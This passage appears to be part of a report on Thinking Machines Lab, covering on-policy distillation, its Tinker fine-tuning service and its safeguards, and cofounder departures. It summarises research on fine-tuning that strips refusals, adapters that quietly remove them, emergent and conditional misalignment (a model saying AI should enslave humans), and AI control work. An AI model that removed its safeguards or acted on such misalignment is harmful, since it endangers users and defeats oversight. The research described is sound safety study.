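One bit of feedback per answer gives a model little to learn from. If the model gets a long calculation wrong, the feedback doesn't identify which step failed. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, can give feedback on every token. In the usual version, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. It therefore practices only on text of the teacher's quality and doesn't learn to recover from mistakes the teacher would never make. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token.

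| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised imitation | The teacher | On every token |
| Reinforcement learning | The student | One score per answer |
| On-policy distillation | The student | On every token |

The grade comes from the KL divergence, this time between student and teacher instead of sampler and trainer. Let s(x) be the probability that the student gives to token x, and t(x) the probability that the teacher gives it after the same text. For each position, training tries to reduce

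reverse KL = sum over all tokens x of s(x) × log(s(x) ÷ t(x))

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The student gives Sydney 0.6, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.6 × log(0.6 ÷ 0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.1) = 0.66 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.41

The lab's program computes log(t ÷ s) only for the token that the student actually wrote, rather than working out the whole sum, and uses the result as the reward. The reward is −1.10 for Sydney and +0.85 for Canberra, so the student becomes less likely to write Sydney and more likely to write Canberra. Over many samples, the average reward equals minus the divergence.

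The teacher only has to process the student's text once, which takes much less compute than generating its own answer. In one example from the post, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and does not account for the ice melting. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It does not penalize the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text.

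"Reverse" means that the sum weights each token by the student's probability. Tokens the student never writes get no feedback, so the method refines behavior the student already shows at least occasionally. The lab therefore usually began with some ordinary supervised training.

Thinking Machines called the reward "unhackable" because the student model can score well only by doing what the teacher model would probably do. This avoids the risk of a badly chosen reward, but it also limits the student to the teacher's level and passes on the teacher's faults.

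### Benchmark results and savings

The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate 400,000 worked answers, after which it scored 60% on AIME'24, a mathematics competition test. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by imitation alone would have taken about 2 million examples. On that estimate, distillation used about one-ninth as much compute if the teacher's answers already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if someone had to generate them.

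Both ratios depend on an extrapolation, since the lab never ran the training on 2 million examples. The test is also so small that the gain amounts to only three problems. The Qwen team's earlier comparison is firmer because the team ran both kinds of training. Starting from the same kind of model, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

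The largest claimed saving comes from another experiment. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, and the lab estimated that this took 50 to 100 times less computation, though the teacher still had to be trained with reinforcement learning first. According to the lab, most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, and teaching a strategy takes little computation once a model has found it. In a further test, the student model nearly matched its teacher after training on 5,120 graded attempts at a single mathematics problem.

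*On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL* (Tang, 2025), released eleven days after the post, provides a separate implementation with scripts for reproducing its training runs. Fu, Huang and colleagues write that the method is increasingly common in training reasoning models, and that the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have also reported using it.

On-policy distillation does not always work. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. The student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student has not already encountered in training. A teacher may score higher on tests without having such abilities.

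In June 2026, the lab updated its post to say that it had retired the original student and teacher models from Tinker, its fine-tuning service, and rewritten the published recipes for newer Qwen models.

### A model that learned company documents and forgot instructions

The lab also used distillation to repair a model. It wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. It used its own set of questions to measure the model's knowledge, and IF-eval, a public test, to measure how well the model followed instructions.

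| Model | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone nearly halved the instruction score. Mixing in chat examples limited the loss, but no mixture prevented it. Neither did LoRA, which also reduced how much the model learned from the documents. The lab then trained the damaged model on general chat prompts unrelated to the company, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The instruction score recovered to 83%, and the knowledge score also rose.

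The table shows the lab using distillation to repair the 70/30 model, which had fallen only to 79%. The lab gave no figure for repairing the model that had fallen to 45%.

Training a model on its own earlier answers does not work as well as on-policy distillation. When the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own output, its instruction-following score dropped. Any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's average behavior, so each update moves the model a little. The stored text then no longer matches what the model would write. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch because the student keeps writing new text, while the teacher stays fixed.

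The lab suggested alternating between the two, first adding new knowledge and then doing the repair. Others have since removed the need for a separate teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher is the same model with a worked example in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model trained with a similar method learned a programming task and lost less of its other abilities than one trained with a standard reinforcement learning method.

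A model that keeps teaching itself can also go wrong. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that a fixed teacher becomes outdated over a long series of tasks, while one that is updated quickly can amplify its own errors. Updating the teacher only at intervals was more reliable. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which a model gradually became misaligned through repeated rounds of training on harmless data it had written itself.

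### Could distillation restore lost safety behavior?

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the new data is harmless. The company-documents experiment suggests that developers could restore refusals by using the original model as a teacher. Refusal, like following instructions, is usually trained in at a late stage, and whoever fine-tuned the model normally still has the original. The lab did not test this, but other researchers have, with encouraging results on small models.

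Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, came closest to the lab's recipe. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sports, which made the models misaligned on other subjects too. They then used on-policy distillation with an aligned teacher and general prompts that were not about safety, which reduced misaligned answers to nearly the level of the original models. Supervised training on the aligned teacher's answers worked about as well, so the on-policy part was not essential.

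When the same experiment was reversed, with a misaligned teacher and aligned students, on-policy distillation made the students misaligned, and more strongly than ordinary imitation did. On Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 52.1% of the time. Students that imitated the teachers' filtered, harmless-looking text reached 29.8%, and students trained by on-policy distillation reached 41.2%. In a follow-up test, removing the students' visibly bad answers before each update made almost no difference. A developer who distills from a teacher therefore has to check the teacher itself, not only the training text.

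Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, deliberately damaged a model's safety and then repaired it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries and added 1,500 harmful examples to the training data. The resulting model answered 62.1% of dangerous test prompts harmfully. They repaired it using the original model as the teacher for dangerous prompts and the fine-tuned model as the teacher for database queries. After about 15 minutes of training, harmful answers fell to 2.4%, and the model was still as good at database queries. Despite the title, the training formula scores stored examples rather than text written by the model being trained, so the result is stronger evidence for repair by the original model than for the lab's exact method.

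The results of the repair depended on the format of the prompt. When Guo and colleagues switched the repaired model to a bare format without the usual chat markings, it gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time. The original model, which served as the teacher for the repair, had already answered 18.6% of the prompts harmfully in that format before the attack, and the repaired model inherited this weakness. When the attacker had used the chat format but the defenders carried out the repair in the bare format, the rate of harmful answers in the chat format stayed at 35.6%.

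A model that has been retrained to refuse harmful requests may lose that behavior in the next round of fine-tuning. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model safety training in several ways, then fine-tuned each version on school mathematics. With ordinary safety training, harmful answers rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. On-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training did no better, ending at 15.82%. But when the teacher had learned safe behavior during its original training on text, the student ended at 5.16%. That advantage disappeared once a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful. Most available models have ordinary safety training, so a company that used the lab's recipe would probably have to restore the refusals again after every update.

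Some researchers use the method to give a model safety training in the first place. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the model with safety guidance in its prompt. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning ability than training on stored answers, with the largest gains on the smallest models. *EOPSA* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the approach. Once the student has begun a harmful answer, the teacher's guidance on later tokens becomes unreliable. The safety instructions also change the teacher's style, so the student learns to copy irrelevant wording during much of the training.

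Tests of such a repair also need to cover more than ordinary prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that common fixes can hide bad behavior without removing it, until a particular context triggers it.

The lab could have added a standard refusal test to the company-documents experiment with very little extra work. The test would have shown whether training on the documents weakened the model's refusals and whether distillation restored them. Without such a test, the post does not count toward the best-practices pledge, although others have since built safety methods on the same idea. All three posts count toward the publication pledge.

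### Cheaper for safety research and for misuse

Cheaper fine-tuning lowers the cost of safety research, but also of changing any open-weight model, including for harm. Askin and colleagues used LoRA at rank 32 on about 4,100 examples to make models misaligned, and the same settings to repair them. Making a model misaligned took 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU.

The main benefit for researchers is that they can run more experiments. Askin and colleagues took 12 misaligned versions of each of three models and repaired every version with 12 different datasets, for a total of 432 repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. For every problem, the top-ranked method also improved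 the model's behavior on a test the agents had never seen.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, praises LoRA for lowering the hardware barriers to developing large models. Those lower barriers, and the low cost, also help attackers. Guo and colleagues used LoRA both for their attack and to study the repair, and they warn that someone could publish an adapter that adds a useful skill and quietly removes refusals. The file can be small. At 16 bits per number, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 6 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

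The lab's LoRA post probably helped researchers more than attackers. LoRA had been public since 2021, and removing a model's refusals was already cheap. An attacker needs only one successful run, so saving a third of the computation on an hour's work hardly matters. A research group that trains hundreds of models saves far more and also benefits more from reliable advice on learning rates and layers.

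The balance is less clear for distillation, where the claimed savings are much larger. The method needs only the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which anyone with the hardware can compute for an open-weight model. If an open model has learned a dangerous skill through expensive reinforcement learning, others can copy that skill into a smaller model at a small fraction of the cost.

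## Tinker, the fine-tuning service, since October 2025

Thinking Machines Lab launched its first product, Tinker, on October 1, 2025. Customers use it to fine-tune open-weight models on the lab's computers. The lab still had no model of its own, so the misuse pledge did not strictly apply. But customers could now use Tinker to change how a model behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests.

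### How a customer trains a model

Tinker leaves the customer in charge of each step, whereas some fine-tuning services take a file of examples and return a finished model. The customer writes a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer and contains the data, the rule for scoring the model and the training loop. Thinking Machines Lab supplies the GPUs, spreads the work across them and deals with hardware failures, according to its documentation, *Tinker*.

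Suppose a company wants a model that sorts customer emails under one-word labels. The program makes these calls in order:

1. It asks for a training client and names a base model, such as Qwen3-8B. Tinker attaches a new LoRA adapter to that model. To switch to a larger model, the company changes only the name.
2. It calls `forward_backward` with an email ("I was charged twice this month") and the right label ("billing"). The server measures how far the model is from that label and computes the slope of the error for every number in the adapter. The adapter does not change yet.
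3. It calls `optim_step`, which uses those slopes to update the adapter. The program then repeats steps 2 and 3 with more emails.
4. It calls `sample`, which makes the model label emails it has not seen, so the company can check its accuracy.
5. It calls `save_state`, which stores a checkpoint, a copy of the adapter at that moment. The company can resume training from it later.

For a one-token label, the error in step 2 is

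error = −ln(probability of the right label)

If the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.20, the error is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.90, the error falls to 0.11. In step 3 a standard algorithm called Adam changes each number in the adapter by this rule:

new number = old number − learning rate × (m ÷ √v)

Here m is a running average of the slope and v is a running average of its square. On the first step, m ÷ √v is about +1 or −1 for every number whose slope isn't zero. At a learning rate of 0.0001, which Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* uses in its examples, each of those numbers therefore moves by about 0.0001. The adapter's B matrix starts at zero, which makes every slope in its other matrix, A, zero as well, so only B moves at first.

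Reinforcement learning uses the same calls in a different order. The program calls `sample` first, scores the answers on the customer's computer, and then passes the answers and scores to `forward_backward`. Customers can also write their own error formulas. Usually, the server returns the model's log-probabilities and the customer's machine applies the formula, so the lab doesn't receive the formula. The calls are simple enough to teach, and the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* includes them.

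### Many customers on one base model

Tinker offers only LoRA, not full fine-tuning. The lab justifies this with its own finding that LoRA often performs as well, but LoRA also makes the service much cheaper to run. For customer i, a layer of the model computes

outputᵢ = W × xᵢ + (α ÷ r) × Bᵢ × Aᵢ × xᵢ

where xᵢ is that customer's input. The large matrix W is the same for everyone, and only the small matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ belong to the customer. A server can therefore compute the first term for many customers in one batch and add each customer's second term separately.

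Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model the lab named at launch, has about 235 billion weights and takes up about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Under full fine-tuning, 50 customers would need 50 altered copies, or 23.5 terabytes, plus extra memory for training. With LoRA, they need one shared copy and 50 adapters. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025) also described customers as sharing one model's core parameters.

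Pooling work from different training runs also keeps the chips busy, as batching requests does in inference. Thinking Machines Lab said it chose LoRA to make this pooling possible.

### From private beta to a business

At launch Tinker was free and in private beta, with a waitlist. It offered 14 text-only models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The lab also released the Tinker Cookbook, an open-source library of training methods that run on the service.

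Thinking Machines Lab ended Tinker's waitlist on December 12, 2025, and opened the service to everyone. That day it also added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two models that accept images. Customers could now connect a model to any software written for OpenAI's programming interface, even while the model was training.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker*, published on October 15, 2026, reports that the lab had added more than 20 models since launch, including models from DeepSeek, Nvidia's Nemotron family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, along with the lab's own Inkling, which added audio in July 2026. The first customers were AI researchers who didn't want to manage their own GPUs. Companies followed, and the lab wrote that their demands had shifted its attention toward speed, security and inference.

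The cookbook grew too, partly from customers' own projects. One recipe covers self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. The lab reported that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test of using software tools rose from 42.9% to 63.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 70.6% with self-distillation. Anyone can read and reuse the cookbook's code, so it counts toward the publication pledge. It counts toward the research-materials pledge only as a general tool, since the recipes the lab named in its review are for tasks such as mathematics, search and forecasting.

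None of the headings in the one-year review concerns misuse. Its privacy and security section describes how Tinker protects customers' data with encryption, access controls and logs that a customer's administrators can inspect. These features matter to banks and hospitals, but they don't stop a customer from using Tinker to cause harm.

### Who got in, and under what rules

The lab named four groups that used Tinker before launch: a Princeton group working on tools for mathematicians, a chemistry group at Stanford, a reinforcement learning group at Berkeley, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It then admitted people from the waitlist. In the launch post, it described no admission criteria or background checks. The waitlist ended after ten weeks, along with any screening it provided.

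Since then the main written safeguard has been Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on January 10. The terms require lawful use and forbid fraud, spam, malicious code, anything that "promotes hatred, violence, or harm", and any use the lab considers harmful or objectionable "in our sole discretion". None of the rules mentions weapons or removing a model's refusals.

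The general ban on harm already covers someone who wants help with a nerve agent. The rules are less clear when the customer's purpose is legitimate. A safety researcher may need to train a deliberately deceptive model to study it, and a novelist may want a model that doesn't refuse to write violent scenes. Neither can tell from the policy whether the lab would object, because the policy has no exception for research and leaves the decision to the lab. The lab had promised to prevent misuse "while maximizing users' freedom", but it has published no interpretation of this broad rule, so customers can't be sure how much freedom they have.

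Customers who fine-tune another company's model must also obey that company's terms, to which the lab is not a party. The lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), issued on July 15, covers the original weights and modified versions of the lab's own models. It overrides the service terms where the two conflict.

### Monitoring and suspension

Under the service terms, the lab may review customers' activity and content, manually or automatically, to check compliance and for "other trust and safety purposes", but it has no obligation to.

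Because training happens on its servers, the lab is well placed to see how customers use Tinker. It receives the text they train on, the prompts they send and the answers their models give, but not necessarily the rule they use to score those answers. In reinforcement learning, each reward is sent as a number, and a customer could give the same number to an answer for being correct or for being dangerous in a way the customer wanted. A reviewer would have to infer the customer's aim from the prompts and from which answers scored well.

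A privacy promise may also limit the lab's options. The lab tells customers that it will not use their content "to develop or improve our technologies", which includes training models on it. On a plain reading, the lab could run an existing abuse detector over customers' data but could not use that data to build a better one. This limit is a tradeoff for privacy rather than an oversight, since many customers would not upload confidential records without such a promise.

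The lab can suspend access immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer has broken the acceptable-use rules, poses a security risk, may be committing fraud or could expose the lab or others to liability. It can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, with written notice. Customers who leave in good standing normally get 30 days to download their data and checkpoints. Customers removed for a breach have no such right, so the lab can withhold any checkpoints they have not downloaded.

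These are wide powers, but the lab does not say in its terms or its one-year review how it uses them. It does not report how many accounts it has suspended, how many applicants it has refused, or what its checks look for. It also does not report what share of training runs it reviews, so an outsider cannot tell whether it reviews all of them or none. Nor does it say whether it tests a fine-tuned model before a customer exports it.

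Tinker's terms forbid using it for "benchmarking or competitive analysis" of the service and forbid bypassing its restrictions. The first rule is presumably meant for competitors, but as written it could also cover outside researchers who submit harmful training data to measure how often the lab catches it. They would then need the lab's permission.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

A customer can accidentally damage a model's safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because of patterns in its weights, and fine-tuning changes its behavior through an adapter that acts on the same layers. The error score measures only the new task. If the examples are all school mathematics, a change that improves the mathematics but weakens refusals lowers the error just as well as one that leaves them alone, so nothing in the training corrects the damage.

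In the mathematics experiment by Shang and colleagues, harmless training data raised a small model's rate of harmful answers more than fivefold. Deliberate attacks, such as the one by Guo and colleagues, do much more damage.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects far from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When they asked it a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none.

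In a control experiment in the same work, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security class. The model trained on this data did not become misaligned in this way. A company that screened training data by examining only the answers would have treated the two datasets alike.

The lab could easily warn customers about accidental damage. It already hosts both the original model and the fine-tuned one, so it could give each the same 500 dangerous prompts and show the customer the results. At the rates in the mathematics experiment, harmful answers would rise from about 13 to about 71, far too large a difference to be chance. A fall in refusals would not prove bad intent, and some customers would have good reasons to ignore it, but a company about to offer the model to the public would want to know.

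Such a test would miss some problems. The models trained on flawed code still refused most openly harmful requests, so their refusal scores would have made them seem much safer than their other answers showed. The service terms leave this problem entirely to the customer, who is responsible for whether the training data is "appropriate and sufficient" and must cover the lab's losses if a fine-tuned model leads to a legal claim.

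### What hosting lets the lab control

A hosted service can prevent some misuse that a developer of downloadable weights cannot. Tinker combines the two approaches. Thinking Machines Lab hosts the training but also provides a call that exports the trained weights in a format other programs can read, and customers can run them with any inference provider.

| Where the customer works | What the lab can see | What the lab can stop |
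|---|---|---|
| Trains and runs the model on Tinker | Training text, prompts and answers | Further training and further use |
| Trains on Tinker, then exports the checkpoint | Training text and any answers generated before export | Further training, but not use of the exported copy |
| Downloads the public base model and trains it elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing |

Export is therefore the last point at which the lab can control the model. If it discovers a week later that a customer trained a model to write fraudulent messages, it can close the account, but the customer still has the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls the release of a model's weights irreversible. Exporting a checkpoint is also irreversible, although at first only one customer has the weights, not the whole public.

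One objection to stricter control is that it would achieve little, because nearly every model on Tinker is already public. A customer whom the lab rejects can download the same base model and train it privately. Askin and colleagues showed in their experiments that this is easy for small models.

The objection is weaker for the largest models. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fills 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each before any training begins. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces this to seven GPUs, but the user still has to make them work together. Tinker's main attraction is that it handles this engineering work for its customers, including careless and malicious ones. The lab's checks could therefore make the most difference for the models that are hardest to train at home, which are probably also the most capable.

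Even a customer blocked from Tinker has alternatives. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* documents a training server that is compatible with Tinker's programming interface, so much of a program written for Tinker could run on other hardware. Thinking Machines Lab encouraged such projects in a November 2025 call for community contributions, which asked for "a clean self-hosted implementation of the Tinker training API". Compatible servers protect customers from depending on one supplier and fit the lab's stated belief in openness, but they also make exclusion from Tinker mostly an inconvenience for anyone who can rent enough GPUs.

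Monitoring can still help, because many people who misuse a service are not skilled or determined, and a check at export would stop some of them. The lab would also learn from the check how people try to misuse fine-tuning, the kind of knowledge it promised to gain from monitoring and share with other developers.

### Safety research on the service

Redwood Research was the only safety organization among the early users the lab named. It used reinforcement learning on Tinker to train Qwen3-32B on difficult tasks in AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to defeat them. Testing such safeguards requires models that are good at attacking them, and reinforcement learning is one way to train those models. Redwood's work shows that Tinker was usable for serious safety experiments, but the lab reported no results from it in the launch post.

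About a week after the launch, Redwood Research predicted in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security* that Tinker would make reinforcement learning experiments substantially easier and lead to more safety papers that use them on large models. The prediction is plausible because safety groups are often small and few can spare engineers to run a GPU cluster. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab lowered the cost further by offering up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per grant (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*).

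Redwood was at least as interested in the interface's design. Researchers can do many kinds of experiments through Tinker's calls without direct access to the model. An AI company could use the same arrangement internally so that fewer of its researchers, human or AI, can access the weights of its most advanced models. This would make the weights harder to steal, because an employee who can only call `forward_backward` and `sample` can't copy the weights file.

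The arrangement would work only if the company disabled the export call that Tinker gives its customers. Even then, an employee or an AI agent with permission to train could weaken a model's refusals, and one with permission to sample could collect enough answers to train an imitation. But both actions would go through a small set of calls that the company could log and limit, which is easier to supervise than direct access to the machines that hold the weights.

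## October 2025 to July 2026: the cofounders who left

Four of Thinking Machines Lab's six cofounders left within ten months. Only Mira Murati and the chief scientist, John Schulman, remain, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026). Nobody gives AI safety as a reason in the press accounts of the four departures.

| Cofounder | Left the lab | Went to | Reason given | Next move |
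|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | "Personal reasons", according to the lab | Leaving Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | January 14, 2026 | OpenAI | Disputed | Google DeepMind, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | January 14, 2026 | OpenAI | None reported | Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | July 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Illness and stress | |

### Andrew Tulloch and Meta's offers

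Meta tried to buy the lab before hiring anyone from it. Murati refused, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then approached more than a dozen of her employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Palazzolo reported in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that Meta offered several of the lab's researchers large pay packages in summer 2025 and all of them declined.

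On October 10, 2025, nine days after the lab launched Tinker, Tulloch told colleagues that he was leaving. He was returning to Meta, his former employer. Hagey and Bobrowsky (2025), in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta*, quote a spokeswoman as saying he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons".

Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta had called "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. If the figure is roughly right, Tulloch would have needed to own about an eighth of the lab, at investors' valuation, to match the offer on paper. Shares in a young private company are also hard to sell.

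### The dispute over Barret Zoph

On January 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher from the lab's founding team. The same day, Murati announced that the lab had parted ways with Zoph, its technology chief, and that Soumith Chintala would replace him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Chintala co-created PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models, while at Meta.

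Thinking Machines and OpenAI explained Zoph's exit differently. Murati told staff that the lab had fired him for "unethical conduct", according to a person who spoke to The Information. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told her staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo also said OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him.

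The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* relays a longer account from The Wall Street Journal. According to the Journal, Zoph and two others argued at a meeting that he should have more power over decisions. Murati responded by asking why he had not been doing his job in recent months, and fired him two days later. The Journal's sources said she had learned the previous summer that he was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. Zoph told the newspaper that the lab fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He said the lab never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and he called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

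Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. None of these reports connects the phrase "unethical conduct" with the safety of the lab's models.

Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message while Murati was still telling the staff about Zoph's firing, and she was reportedly caught off guard, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Simo said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". If so, both men had probably been planning to leave before Murati fired Zoph, even though the timing makes their resignations look like a protest.

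Reports emerged the next day that two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving, Guy for OpenAI. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) cited a secondhand account from an anonymous former OpenAI researcher in contact with the lab's employees. This person said that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The person also said that there had been frustration inside the lab about the direction of its products, but that the lab had recently resolved the problem. Kahn and Goldman also suggested that young labs struggle to get enough chips for research because established companies buy in much larger volumes and get priority from suppliers.

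At OpenAI, Zoph was to report to Simo rather than to the head of research, and Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph. Kahn and Goldman thought this could mean either that the three men wanted to build products or that Simo saw a chance to damage a rival that was trying to raise money. The lab had been discussing a funding round at a $50 billion valuation.

### Lilian Weng

Weng had more experience of safety work than any other cofounder. She joined OpenAI around 2018 and first worked on a robotic hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube. From 2021 she led applied research there, including classifiers that detect harmful content and methods for reducing unsafe output. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, she combined OpenAI's safety work on released products into one team, Safety Systems, which covered safety evaluations, red-teaming, content moderation and the software that enforces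 safety rules in live products. The team grew to more than 80 people. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reported these details in *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026).

OpenAI made Weng vice president of research and safety in August 2024, and she announced her resignation that November. She wrote that after nearly seven years she wanted to start afresh and explore something new. Unlike some others who had left OpenAI, she did not cite safety as a reason.

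Her role at Thinking Machines Lab is much less clear. The lab never published a list of its founders' duties, so Huxiu could not establish which team or product she led. No public document confirms that she ran safety, though her record makes it plausible.

She published *Why We Think*, a survey of how models reason and correct their own mistakes, on her personal blog in 2025. On July 4, 2026, she followed it with *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, about how the software around a model, such as its tools, memory and tests, can help it get better at research. Neither post describes the lab's own work, but they suggest that she had become interested in self-improving AI before she left.

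Weng published her farewell letter to colleagues on July 27, 2026, and worked her last day on July 28. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that "consistent stress and workload" had taken her "beyond what my health can sustain physically" (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). She did not name an illness. She had tried to take sick leave while the lab was rushing to finish its first open-weight model, Inkling, but felt guilty about stopping while everyone else kept working. She also considered a smaller role at the lab but decided that she could not commit only partly to a job.

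On July 29 OpenAI confirmed that Weng was coming back. She would lead an internal research team supporting several lines of work, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve their own training or design their successors. Murati said she would miss Weng and was glad that Weng had put her health first.

Weng had written that she still loved AI and wanted a job with a clearer scope and a more predictable environment, and not as a cofounder. Her OpenAI post fits that description, even though she returned quickly and to one of the most competitive companies in the industry. A founder has to recruit, raise money and answer for the whole company, while the leader of a research team mostly does not. People outside OpenAI don't know whether the hours are shorter.

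Constantin, Ramesh and Huxiu all describe her new job as research on making AI better at improving AI, not as safety work, so the job doesn't suggest that she left for a company more committed to safety either. Recursive self-improvement is a major worry in AI safety because people may be unable to check each new system before it helps to build the next. Someone with her background could make the work safer, but OpenAI has not said that it hired her for that reason.

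### Lost confidence, money or private reasons

The case that the founders had lost confidence in the lab rests mainly on the departures in January. After an argument about who should make decisions and some complaints about product plans, three people left for the same rival on one day, and reports of two more departures followed the next day. Founders also know more about a company's prospects than outsiders do, and usually have the most to gain by staying.

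Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) offers a related explanation, that founders of AI startups are less committed than earlier founders, who stuck with their companies through hard times. This would put the problem with the cofounders rather than the lab.

Pay explains more of the pattern. Meta and OpenAI could offer cash or shares that employees can soon sell, whereas the lab's shares might eventually be worth a great deal or nothing. But pay cannot be the only factor, because the researchers Meta approached in summer 2025 all turned it down. Tulloch had changed his mind by October, and it is not public whether Meta improved its offer or his circumstances changed.

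The first three left their next employers, or decided to leave, within a year, which also weakens the idea that they were passing judgment on Thinking Machines Lab. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported that Metz left OpenAI for Meta after about seven months. Two days after that report, Zoph said he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch was leaving after eleven months and had delayed his exit until Meta launched a new family of models.

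Other companies were losing senior people too. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a coauthor of the paper that introduced the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded with safety as its stated aim, lost its cofounder Daniel Gross to Meta. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) treats Weng's move as part of the same trend.

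When satisfied people leave as well as dissatisfied ones, a departure reveals little about what the person thought. Suppose that, with offers like these around, 80% of founders who have lost confidence would leave, and so would 50% of those who have not. An observer who starts at even odds and then sees a founder go should put the chance of lost confidence at

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) = 62%

The numbers are invented, but they show why an exit during a bidding war is weaker evidence than one in a quiet job market. Several exits would be stronger evidence if each person had decided independently, but Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left as a group and probably did not decide independently.

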